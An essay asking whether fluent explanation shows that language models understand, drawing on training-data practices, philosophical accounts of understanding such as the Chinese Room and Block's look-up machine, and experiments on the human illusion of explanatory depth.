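# Does producing fluent explanations show that a model understands?

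## The question and the terms it needs

People commonly judge whether someone understands a subject by asking them to explain it. For example, a teacher asks a student what a haiku is. The student answers that it is a short Japanese form of poetry, usually written in English as three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and that it tends to describe a single moment, often with some sign of the season. The teacher concludes that the student understands what a haiku is, and therefore expects that the student could probably write a passable one and would notice an extra line in one on the board.

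A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces the same answer in a second or two, usually better phrased. Does the teacher's conclusion hold for the model too? Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, observes that fluent explanation has long counted as a sign of understanding, and argues that this sign fails for language models. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, make a milder claim. They argue that in people, the abilities to explain a thing, do it, predict it and find mistakes in it tend to occur together, so it is reasonable to expect the others after seeing one. They think this expectation is risky with models, because separate internal mechanisms may support each ability.

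The answer matters to people who take advice from models, such as a doctor deciding how far to trust an unexpected diagnosis from one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by a model shifted people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. The answer also matters to people who build tests, because an exam that asks for definitions measures understanding only if good definitions come mostly from those who understand.

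### How a model comes to produce explanations

In the first stage of training, developers gather a very large body of text. Most of it comes from the web (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), and they add code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias. They cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting network, called a base model, produces running text by predicting one token after another.

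Such a collection contains many good explanations, partly because developers select for them. The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of the training of its Olmo models, so anyone can inspect the selection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, with 76 percent from web pages and almost 14 percent from academic documents. To rank the web pages by quality, the Olmo team trained a small classifier on examples of good text, which included instruction and chat data as well as answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for plain explanations and vote on the replies. The recipe comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which paired each question with its top-voted answer and dropped any answer that scored below five. A web page therefore ranks highly partly because it resembles explanations that many readers liked, and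 the Olmo team repeated high-ranking pages in the final mix.

Developers still filter training data this way. From one web collection, *OPEN-1B* (2026) kept only the pages with an educational score of at least 3, about a quarter of the collection. At the largest scale, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, including reference, educational, scientific and technical material, plus synthetic text from earlier models. A concept as common as the haiku very likely appears there many thousands of times, in definitions, lesson plans, quiz answers and arguments about syllables.

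A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is a haiku?", it may well produce a second quiz question, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described this mismatch between predicting a web page and following a user's instructions, and the remedy it presented became standard. Developers first tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, which, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), teaches it the format of instruction and response. Then people compare the model's outputs, and further tuning makes the kind they prefer more likely. In 2022, raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still lists "preference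 selection" among the tasks of its paid workers.

People's preferences are partly related to what is true, but other things influence them too. In *PRISM-X* (2026), where users chose between replies from different models, each additional 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the user would choose it. With length held constant, specificity was the best predictor of a high rating, and tuning on preferences amplified the traits that people rewarded. Long, specific answers are often better, but a rater choosing between two explanations sees only their wording.

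This training history shows what developers rewarded but not what the network learned as a result, so it cannot settle by itself whether a model understands, though some writers think it does. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) takes a cautious position, hypothesising that training rewards understanding only indirectly, where understanding helps to reproduce the training text. Barolo goes further and denies that models have understood a single word of that text in the way people understand a sentence. Queloz and Beckmann, however, describe a small network that researchers trained on a table of sums. At first it appeared only to memorise them, but after much longer training it had formed a compact procedure that also worked on sums outside its training examples. The training objective cannot show whether something similar happened with haiku, because it would be the same either way.

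Many current models have been further trained to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These are called reasoning models, or thinking models. Ettinger and colleagues produced theirs by tuning on examples with long written reasoning, then on preferences, then by reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks where a program can check the result. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that such models still work by repeatedly predicting the next token. But each written step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so the model can do more computation before it answers. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while the previous generation's model of the same size, which did not write out such steps, scored 4.6 percent. The two models also differ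 in their training data, so the written steps do not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large enough that when an experiment finds that models fall short, it is worth checking whether those models could write out their steps.

### Fluent, correct and grasped

An explanation is fluent if it reads well and hangs together, and correct if its statements are true. A teacher wants an explanation that comes from the student's own grasp of the subject, which is a third property. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. A confident paragraph that describes the haiku as a fourteen-line poem is fluent but wrong. A child who says "it's the tiny one, you count, five and then, um, seven" is hardly fluent but has clearly grasped something. Correct statements can also come from a student who understands very little, as in the familiar case, described in the Internet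 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, of a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook.

Chacón Sartori measured how often well-formed reasons are correct. In one task, a language model repeatedly chose settings meant to make a computer program run faster and stated why each choice should help. Its choices improved the result 72 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of its stated reasons matched the measurements. For one program, its stated reason for the gains was fewer cache misses (failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory), but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2 percent. In another task, choosing settings for training a neural network, only 60 percent of the choices helped, but 90 percent of the reasons matched. Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 points in the scores for reasons, and did not score coherence separately, on the grounds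 that the required answer format kept every chain of reasoning orderly. Two tasks are weak evidence about language models in general, but they show that explanations of the same orderly form can be mostly right in one domain and mostly wrong in another, so a reader can't judge from the form whether an explanation is correct.

Readers can check whether an explanation is correct by comparing it with the facts, but they can't see from the text whether the model grasps what it is explaining. Philosophers also disagree about what grasp consists in.

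A subject explanation is an account of something in the world, such as what a haiku is, how a lock works, or how to add two numbers. A model can also give an account of its own working, meaning how it reached a particular answer. In a case that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, researchers traced the internal computation Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When a user asks how it arrived at 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. This is a sound subject explanation but a false account of Claude's own working.

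According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, this is to be expected, because asking a model "why?" only prompts more prediction, which produces a story about the domain with no trace of the mechanism. The paper adds that people have the same limitation, since speakers have no access to the workings of their own brains. Psychological work from 1977, cited by Chacón Sartori, supports this comparison, as people gave plausible reasons for their choices that had little to do with how they had chosen. So a model's false account of how it works does not discredit what it produces about haiku or addition. But it does mean that nobody can find out whether a model grasps addition simply by asking it how it adds.

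Explaining is only one of the things a test can ask for. Generation means producing an answer, a text or an example from scratch, such as a definition or a haiku about rain. Discrimination means picking the right answer from several candidates, such as the one haiku among four short poems. Verification means judging whether a single given answer is correct, such as whether a poem is a haiku. Raw scores on these tasks are not directly comparable, because blind guessing finds the haiku among four poems a quarter of the time and gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, but almost never produces a haiku. Teachers seldom test a student in all these ways, because a person who can write a decent haiku can nearly always recognise one. *The Generative AI Paradox* gave a reason in 2023 not to assume this of models. It found that models of that year often beat people at producing text and images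 but did worse than people at choosing among candidates.

### Part of understanding, or evidence of it

The teacher's inference contains two claims. The first is that being able to explain is part of understanding, just as knowing how the pieces move is part of being able to play chess. The second is that explaining is evidence of understanding, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. People switch between the two without noticing, which rarely matters with students.

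For models, it matters a lot whether we claim that explaining is part of understanding or that it is evidence of understanding. The first claim depends on what understanding requires, which philosophers dispute. The second depends on who produces the explanations and how they come by them, so it can hold for one population and fail for another. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence of infection in a doctor's waiting room but poor evidence in people leaving a sauna. Similarly, the teacher could be right about students and wrong about language models while using "understand" in the same sense for both. Accepting the first claim would not justify the inference either, because a model that can explain could still lack the other parts of understanding.

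An explanation is strong evidence of understanding if people who understand the subject often give it and people who do not almost never would. If both groups would give it about equally often, it is almost no evidence of understanding, however good the explanation is. When called on without warning, a student who does not know what a haiku is will probably mumble something about short poems, so a clear answer is strong evidence that the student understands. The same answer is weaker evidence if the definition was on last night's homework sheet. This is why teachers ask for an example that was not on the sheet.

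A language model is somewhat like a student who has seen every homework sheet. Even if it had picked up only how people write about haiku, it would very likely define one well, because its training text contains many good definitions and it was later tuned towards answers that readers like. A model that grasped the concept would very likely define it well too, so a good definition is weak evidence of understanding, though not evidence against it. This weakness applies particularly to stock explanations of common concepts. It is much harder to use familiar phrases to explain exactly what goes wrong in the third line of a poem written this morning.

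The comparison between students and models also has a weakness. Teachers have met many students who did not understand, so they have a fair idea of what such students can produce. Nobody has a collection of models already sorted by whether they understand, from which to count how often each kind explains a concept well. Much of the disagreement about models is about these unknown rates. Sceptics suppose that a system without understanding could produce almost any explanation, while their opponents doubt that it would get very far. Performance of other kinds is also evidence of understanding. Anthropic reports improved capabilities in novel mathematical and scientific reasoning for Claude Fable 5.1, and someone who already credits the model with understanding on that basis learns little more from its definition of a haiku. Even without these rates, researchers can compare a model's explanations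 with the rest of its performance on the same concept and count how often the two agree.

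## Is being able to explain part of understanding?

Most philosophical work on understanding is about understanding why something is so, such as why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Nearly everyone in the field accepts that a person can know a correct explanation and still not understand. The usual example comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, and Grimm retells it in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A family comes home to a burned-down house, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes the chief, so he now knows why the house burned down and could repeat the explanation to a neighbour, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

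Philosophers disagree about what the boy lacks. If it is the ability to explain, then explaining is part of understanding. If it is something else that usually produces good explanations, then explaining is only evidence of understanding.

### What the boy lacks

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills holds that being able to explain is only one part of understanding. She thinks someone who understands why a thing is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Grimm reports one of Hills's examples, in which a person accepts from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, but cannot answer when asked about fish or about animals kept in better conditions.

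Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, argues that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, which is different from being able to give one. Grasping also takes more than knowing. Someone might know Newton's laws, and know from a reliable source that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them, without seeing how they follow. Strevens says that this person does not understand Kepler's laws. Strevens also says that a creationist who thinks a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year does not understand how it formed, however thoroughly they have absorbed that story, because the story is false. The 2013 paper offers no theory of what grasping is. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes that it is an ability to recognise instances, so the boy would grasp what faulty wiring is to the extent that he could tell it from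 sound wiring.

Peter Lipton argued the opposite in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009), that a person can understand something without having an explanation of it. His best-known example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. After playing with one, a person may understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, yet be unable to say why without pointing at the model. Lipton held that something nobody can make explicit is not an explanation, so this person understands without having one. Strevens replies that the person does grasp an explanation, though someone else would have to state it. They disagree about whether to call what the person grasps an explanation, but they agree that people can understand something without being able to explain it.

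Grimm thinks that understanding is a grasp of how things depend on each other. I can accept from a calculator that 207 and 86 make 293, or I can see that they could not make anything else. In the same way, the boy accepts a true sentence about wiring, while an electrician sees how the fire depended on the wiring. Following James Woodward's work on causation, we can check for this kind of grasp by asking what would have happened if things had been different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) builds on Woodward and names controlling, predicting and explaining something as three ways of showing that one understands it, though Ylikoski insists on explanation only in science.

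Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2018) treats understanding as a matter of economy. A person understands something to the extent that they have a compact representation from which they can work out useful information about it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, illustrate the idea with someone who has to report the weather hour by hour, writing R for rain and D for dry, which takes 24 letters a day. If this person discovers that a cold front always brings six hours of rain, they can report just the hour when the rain starts, plus any exceptions. In general, a model M compresses a body of data D when

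L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is length in bits. L(M) is the cost of writing down the model (here, the rule about cold fronts), and L(D|M) is the cost of whatever the model fails to predict (the starting hour and the exceptions). Kepler's laws compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations in this way. But a stenographer who copied Brahe's tables into shorthand would shorten them too, and would learn nothing about planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression usually comes with understanding but is not the same thing. What matters is whether the short version captures the structure of the subject or only that of the notation.

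Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, starts by asking why people need a word like "understands". Hannon answers that they use it to identify good explainers, because they want explanations. This may seem backwards, since people presumably explain well because they understand. Hannon replies that anyone who defines a good explainer as someone who understands still has to say what understanding is, whereas we can work out what understanding is from what being a good explainer requires.

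Queloz and Beckmann reverse Hannon's proposal. In their view, people need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from, but they can't watch a pilot or a doctor in every situation. So they look for an inner condition that makes competence likely to last in new situations. That condition is having a mental model of how the parts of a subject fit together, good enough to predict and so to compress what happens. Explaining is a social act in which a speaker signals that they have such a model and tries to pass it on. The signal is unreliable, because a great scholar can give an incomprehensible lecture. Queloz and Beckmann list four other signals: accurate predictions, success on hard and unfamiliar problems, good answers to what-if questions, and mistakes that follow a pattern.

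I find this reply more convincing than Hannon's original, partly because it also accounts for why people came to see explaining as so central to understanding. People have reason to organise what they understand into short statements of principles, because these are quick to check and easy to teach. Queloz and Beckmann expect that a system trained only to predict, with no need to teach or earn trust, will end up with understanding in a form that nobody can read. Language models don't fit this description neatly, because their developers train them on explanations and then reward the ones that readers like. A model could therefore learn to produce fluent explanations without having the understanding that they indicate in people.

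### Four test cases

A student who has memorised a textbook paragraph on why there are two high tides a day might recite it perfectly but be unable to say what would happen if the moon were twice as far away. Hills would say that she lacks most of the relevant abilities, and Strevens that she has an explanation she does not grasp. Grimm would say that she has accepted some sentences without seeing what depends on what. Wilkenfeld, like Queloz and Beckmann, could point out that she has stored a paragraph and cannot work out anything beyond it. Lipton can agree with all of them, because he denied only that explanation is necessary for understanding. The case is awkward for Hannon because a listener could learn about tides from the student, though Hannon could reasonably require a good explainer to handle follow-up questions.

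So reciting a correct explanation is not enough for understanding. The best reply is that understanding comes in degrees and that the student has a little. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, constructs a logic with numbered levels of understanding, in which merely knowing why something is true is the lowest level. That seems a reasonable way to talk, but it doesn't help the teacher predict how the student will do on next week's problems.

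A craftsman can have the opposite profile. Suppose a violin maker thins each top plate until it feels right, and his violins sound excellent, but he can't say what he is feeling for. On Hills's account, he lacks one of the required abilities, so he understands at most in part. Hannon's account is even less favourable, since nobody looking for an explanation should go to him. The others can all credit him with understanding. Lipton would say that he understands without having an explanation, and Strevens that he grasps an explanation he can't articulate. Ylikoski calls such understanding tacit, and Grimm could allow it if the maker sees how the sound depends on the thickness. Queloz and Beckmann, who discuss the similar case of a chess grandmaster's sense of position, add that tacit understanding is also compressed. The violin maker, for instance, is surely not comparing each plate with a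 memory of every plate he has carved.

If the violin maker does understand, being able to explain is not necessary for understanding. A sceptic can reply that his success has some other source. Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that Achilles won his battles mostly through strength and reflexes, which nobody would call understanding. One test would be to give the violin maker an unfamiliar wood. If he adjusts sensibly, his success is hard to attribute to habit.

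In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man finds the characters in the book by their shapes, copies out the characters it gives as a reply, and passes them back. The replies are so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote them. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

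Critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Gilestro gives a neuroscientist's version of this reply in *The Mimicry Trap*. No single region of the brain understands language, yet people do, so a whole can understand even if a part of it does not. Searle answered the general reply by having the man memorise the rule book and leave the room. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't know what the characters mean. Defenders of the reply say that he now carries a second system, which understands Chinese although he does not. At this point the two sides mostly have different intuitions. Gilestro's argument shows that Searle cannot conclude that the room doesn't understand just because the man doesn't, but it leaves open whether the room does.

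The accounts disagree about whether the room as a whole understands. For Hills and Ylikoski, a room that could explain, predict and adapt in Chinese would have a strong claim to understand, and by Hannon's standard it would be a useful explainer. Lipton, who described understanding as knowledge of causes, would ask whether the room has any such knowledge, and Grimm would ask whether anything in it grasps how things depend on one another. On Strevens's 2024 account, a room that handles only text might be able to recognise a haiku but would have trouble recognising rain. Wilkenfeld, and Queloz and Beckmann, have a reason to examine the rule book. If its rules are compact because they capture regularities in the world that the Chinese sentences describe, and not only regularities in the sentences themselves, the room has much of what they ask for.

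In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply stored next to it. It explains tides perfectly and handles every follow-up question, only by looking up stored replies. Most people who hear this agree with Block that the machine is not intelligent, so even perfect conversation does not guarantee intelligence.

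A look-up table poses a serious problem for any account that judges understanding by performance alone. Ylikoski calls understanding a behavioural concept and allows the ability to rest on any basis "as long as the performance is correct", which seems to imply that the table understands. Hills faces the same difficulty unless an ability requires more than reliable output, and so does Hannon. Strevens, Grimm and Lipton can say that the table grasps nothing. The compression accounts handle the case especially well, because the table stores everything without compressing it.

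Gilestro replies that nobody could build the machine. If each of the next hundred words in a conversation could be any of ten, there would be 10^100 possible continuations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block could answer that an impossible machine still refutes a definition, and I think that is right, but it does not refute an inference from evidence. If no machine can hold a long, flexible conversation by look-up, then such a conversation is good evidence that the machine is doing something else. Gilestro applies the point to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, and puts its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is far too small to hold all of that text word for word, but it could still hold the most common passages, probably including a stock explanation of the tides.

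### From explaining to understanding, step by step

With these cases in hand, the argument that a correct and flexible explanation is enough for understanding can be set out as follows.

1. A person understands why something is so if they can explain it correctly, say what would happen if things were different, and extend the explanation to new cases.
2. These abilities are enough for understanding in anything that has them, whether or not it is a person.
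3. Anything that reliably gives correct explanations, and adapts them correctly as the questions change, has these abilities, whatever produces its answers.
4. Some language models do this on some subjects.
5. So those models understand those subjects.

Hills's account supports premise 1. Strevens, Grimm, and Queloz and Beckmann reject it because they consider such abilities only signs of understanding. They could accept a weaker version, that the abilities make understanding likely, but the conclusion would then be only that the models probably understand. Lipton can accept premise 1, since the argument doesn't make explaining necessary for understanding. Searle rejects premise 2, and Block's machine is a counterexample to premise 3. Only premise 4 can be tested by experiment, and people who suspect that models mostly recite will deny it.

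In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann divide the debate about language models into three camps. Anthropomorphisers freely apply words like "understand" to models and can accept the whole argument. Deflationists want to describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms, such as matrix multiplication and pattern-matching, and reject premise 2 for any system of this kind. Indifferentists see no point in asking whether a model understands if its answers are good, so they would stop at 4 and need not reject any premise.

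### The charge of a double standard

Deflationists usually accept premise 1 for people. They say that a student who explains the tides well and handles unexpected questions understands them, but that a model that does the same is imitating understanding. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap and compares it with the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent Bostonians signed a statement that she had written them, a proof that nobody asked of white poets. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the moral stakes are not comparable, but argues that in both cases the critics had decided in advance what the performer could not be, so no performance could count as evidence.

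Arguments about AI often judge machines and people by different standards. Critics discount a model's answers because it learned from text, though people don't usually discount a doctor's knowledge because it came from books. Chess was considered a high point of human intelligence, but after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people reclassified it as calculation. When early language models miscounted the letters in "strawberry", critics took this as proof that the models did not understand language, although the likely cause was that models read tokens rather than single letters. Psychologists usually treat people's systematic mistakes as clues to how the mind works.

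The best reply is that the same output can have different causes, and the cause affects later performance. Queloz and Beckmann point out that two people with identical track records can still perform differently on unfamiliar cases, because only one of them has grasped how the parts of the subject fit together. Asking how a model produced its explanation is therefore a double standard only if the critic never asks it about people, or will not say what answer would be good enough.

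There may be less disagreement here than the tone suggests. Gilestro asks that performance count as evidence, not as proof, and accepts that models may be copying from training text, which researchers can investigate. *The Mimicry Trap* cites a 2026 study in which Feng and colleagues ran a mathematical agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 open conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent solved five of them with apparently new arguments, which mathematicians checked, and the researchers also searched its written reasoning for signs that it had looked the solutions up. Results like this make it very hard to maintain that models only recite, but they give little evidence about whether a particular model is reciting when asked about the tides.

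### Why the question keeps coming back

The indifferentist advises us to judge a model by its outputs and forget about understanding. Queloz and Beckmann test this advice with the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets a surprising diagnosis. She cannot judge the output by whether it is right, because that is what she is trying to find out. The deflationist can tell her that the diagnosis came from pattern-matching, but a ludicrous diagnosis would come from pattern-matching too. She needs to know whether the pattern-matching followed the links between causes, symptoms and treatments or the usual patterns of medical prose.

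She might look at the model's track record instead. Suppose it scores 95 percent on a diagnostic test. Much of that score could come from shortcuts that fail on unusual patients, and she consulted the model because her patient is unusual. Its record on similar cases would help, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she doesn't know yet.

The doctor then asks other questions. Would the diagnosis change if the relevant facts were different? Would it stay the same if the case notes were reworded, and does it agree with what the model says about the course and treatment of the disease? Has the model found a rule that covers many cases, or is it matching this one to a single example? Queloz and Beckmann observe that philosophers ask these questions when they try to say what understanding is. The first is close to Woodward's, and the others resemble those of Hills,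 Grimm and Wilkenfeld. The doctor may never use the word "understanding", but she is using the concept again, or something very like it.

An indifferentist could answer that the doctor also trusts her thermometer without wondering what it understands. That seems to me a fair answer for thermometers. A thermometer does one job, and tomorrow's readings will be much like yesterday's, so its track record covers nearly everything she will use it for. The original argument has force where the cases are varied and new, which is where people most want advice from a model. Even there, it shows only that she needs to draw certain distinctions, not that the human concept of understanding fits the model in every respect.

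Queloz and Beckmann accept this last point, and want to revise the concept of understanding before applying it to models. They would keep its link to trust, but would no longer infer from a good explanation that the explainer has the other abilities, an inference they consider reliable only for people. The doctor could still ask the model to explain its diagnosis, but she would have to ask the other questions even if the explanation was good.

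## What explaining reveals about people's understanding

Even people who doubt that a good explanation shows a model understands usually accept it as evidence that a person does. Researchers have tested this inference about people in two ways. Some asked people to explain things they believed they understood and measured how their confidence changed. Others checked whether students who could state a law or definition could also use it. The confidence experiments mostly support teachers' practice of asking for explanations, while the classroom studies show where that practice fails.

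### The illusion of explanatory depth

*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, 2002) reports a series of experiments in which people rated their understanding of how something works higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, zippers are familiar to most adults, and many would say they know how one works. When they have to write down how the slider makes the teeth lock together, a good number get stuck after a sentence or two.

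*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to rate understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a can opener or a zipper, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, in which each step had to lead to the next. This was demanding, since the version of the original wording used in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (Wilson and Marsh, 2023) asks for "one continuous chain from start to finish", with no gaps.

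After each explanation, participants rated their understanding of the item again. They then answered a diagnostic question that required a grasp of the mechanism, gave another rating, read a short expert explanation and rated their understanding once more. As Ylikoski describes it, these later ratings were about what participants had known at the start, so they had no reason to raise them after learning from the expert explanation. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew.

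The original samples were small. Sixteen graduate students took part in the first study and 33 undergraduates in the second. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation, from the second and third studies, that puts the effect at d = 0.49, where

d = (average rating before − average rating after) / standard deviation

The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would be lower than about 69 percent of the ratings before. Later experiments with more people found the illusion again. Wilson and Marsh asked 51 students to explain a can opener, a piano key, a car ignition, a flush toilet and a zipper, and the students' average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with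 607 people in total.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than the other kinds of knowledge they tested, which included national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report a similar pattern, with no overestimation for procedures and much less for facts and stories than for mechanisms. These differences would not appear if people simply overrated everything they know and became more modest whenever someone checked.

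Ylikoski lists four suggestions from Keil's work for why people might overestimate their understanding of mechanisms in particular. When a bicycle is in front of us, we can see how the pedals drive the wheel, and we may mistake what we see for something we already know. We also confuse levels of explanation, so someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel that they know about the brake lines and pads as well. Explanations have no obvious end point, whereas a person asked for the capital of Mongolia either comes up with a name or doesn't. Finally, people rarely explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

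Other people's knowledge also seems to make people overestimate their own understanding. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes experiments in which people claimed to understand invented phenomena better after reading that scientists understood them. People also rated their understanding higher when they thought they could easily look the answer up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to answers from an AI, which people can now get even more easily than search results.

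Education offers limited protection against the illusion of understanding. According to Gaviria and Corredor, an earlier study found that university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works. Graduates apparently assume they ought to know what their degree covered, and mistake this for knowing it. Keil has described lay understanding as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2012) that, according to recent views, scientists may not be so different. Ylikoski suspects that scientists also suffer from the illusion, partly because they have no higher expert's explanation to compare with their own.

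An unreliable feeling of understanding can still be useful. Ylikoski compares it to a stopping device, which signals when people know enough to carry on with what they are doing. People can ride a bicycle to work without knowing its full mechanics. The feeling causes problems when people treat it as a measure of how much they understand.

### What the fall in ratings shows

Suppose a woman rates her understanding of zippers a 5, writes three vague lines about teeth and a slider, and then lowers her rating to a 3. Writing the lines did not make her forget anything, so if the 3 is closer to the truth, she had overrated her understanding and discovered this by trying to explain. A teacher who asks a class "Does everyone understand?" gets ratings like her first one, and can check them by asking a student to explain.

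The result gives no reason to think that people who explain well lack understanding. Wilson and Marsh looked at which explanations went with the largest falls in people's ratings of their own understanding. Two coders counted the causal links in each explanation, or statements that one part acts on another, such as a user clamping down on the handles of a can opener. Ratings fell further when an explanation had fewer links, and when its writer thought it covered less of what could be said or was missing big parts. So the people who lost confidence were mostly those who had written thin explanations and noticed it.

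People's ratings of how accurate their explanations were did not help to predict the fall once the other measures were accounted for. This suggests a limit on what people can learn from explaining. Writers easily notice a gap because they get stuck, but a false step feels much like a true one. Someone who writes a long, connected but wrong account of how a car ignition works may well go on thinking they understand it. A reader who knows how ignitions work would have to find the mistake.

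Explaining also does not lower everyone's ratings. In the same experiment, 57 percent of the students lowered their rating for the car ignition and 4 percent raised it, but for the flush toilet, 39 percent lowered it and 31 percent raised it. Some of those who raised their rating may have discovered that they knew more than they had thought, and others may have worked out the mechanism as they wrote.

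One objection, which Wilson raises as a possibility, is that the drop in ratings may be regression to the mean. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to be closer to the average when people rate the same thing again. That would explain why ratings fell among people who started high. But regression also raises low ratings, so the whole group's average should stay roughly the same unless the experimenters had picked items with unusually high first ratings. Wilson and Marsh chose their five devices in advance, and the average still fell by about 0.7 points.

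A more serious limitation is that the standard analysis compares ratings only with other ratings. It shows that people changed their minds, and the usual assumption is that their later ratings are more accurate. This assumption has decent support, since the original participants kept their low ratings after a factual question and an expert's explanation had given them more information. Independent tests of knowledge also support it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites a study in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

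### Does explaining itself lower the ratings?

Rozenblit and Keil thought that people discover their ignorance by trying to explain. If so, thinking hard about the subject in some other way should have little effect. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, tested this with eight mental disorders, including depression, schizophrenia and anorexia. Fifty people rated their understanding of each disorder before and after explaining it. Another fifty did so before and after listing as many of its characteristics as they could. The average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained, but barely changed among those who made lists, going from 2.97 to 3.02.

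This comparison is helpful because both groups spent time recalling what they knew. A person can list low mood, poor sleep and loss of appetite without considering how one symptom leads to another. Zemla and Corral describe a study that found the same contrast in political opinions. People who had to explain how a policy would work lowered their ratings of how well they understood it, while people who gave reasons for the policy did not.

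In a 2023 study, Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain one thing and then rate their understanding of several others they had not explained. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people gave lower ratings of their understanding of how snow forms. Writing about zippers can't reveal gaps in someone's knowledge of snow, so at least part of the drop in ratings must have another cause.

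Wilson points out a weakness in the design. Participants explained a single item and then rated everything on one page, which invited them to compare the items. But the effect also spread in Wilson's own experiment, in which people explained six devices and rated twelve. When ratings of the explained devices fell, ratings of the unexplained ones fell even more, whatever the quality of the explanations. In a second experiment, the lower ratings partly lasted for a week and extended to devices the participants had not seen before.

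People can also lower their ratings without explaining anything. According to Wilson, an earlier study found that reflecting on one's ability to explain something reduced ratings, though less than writing out the explanation did. Meyers and colleagues saw a smaller but real drop among people who only copied out an explanation.

Zemla and Corral found that pictures alone can make a large difference to how well people think they understand a device. They asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a desk fan. Half the students saw the devices whole, and half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a car with its hood up or a pen taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with visible parts. Ratings were lower with visible parts for every device except the spray bottle, where there was almost no difference.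 In a second experiment without pictures, students who answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than students who answered questions about what the devices are for.

Zemla and Corral think that people confuse two meanings of "how it works", which can refer to how to use a device or to how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, and a person who can answer that may think they understand the speaker. Pictures of the parts remind people of the second meaning. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz likewise argue that people misread the first rating question in the illusion experiments. On this view, a woman who rates her understanding of zippers as a 5 and later as a 3 may be right both times, because she is answering different questions.

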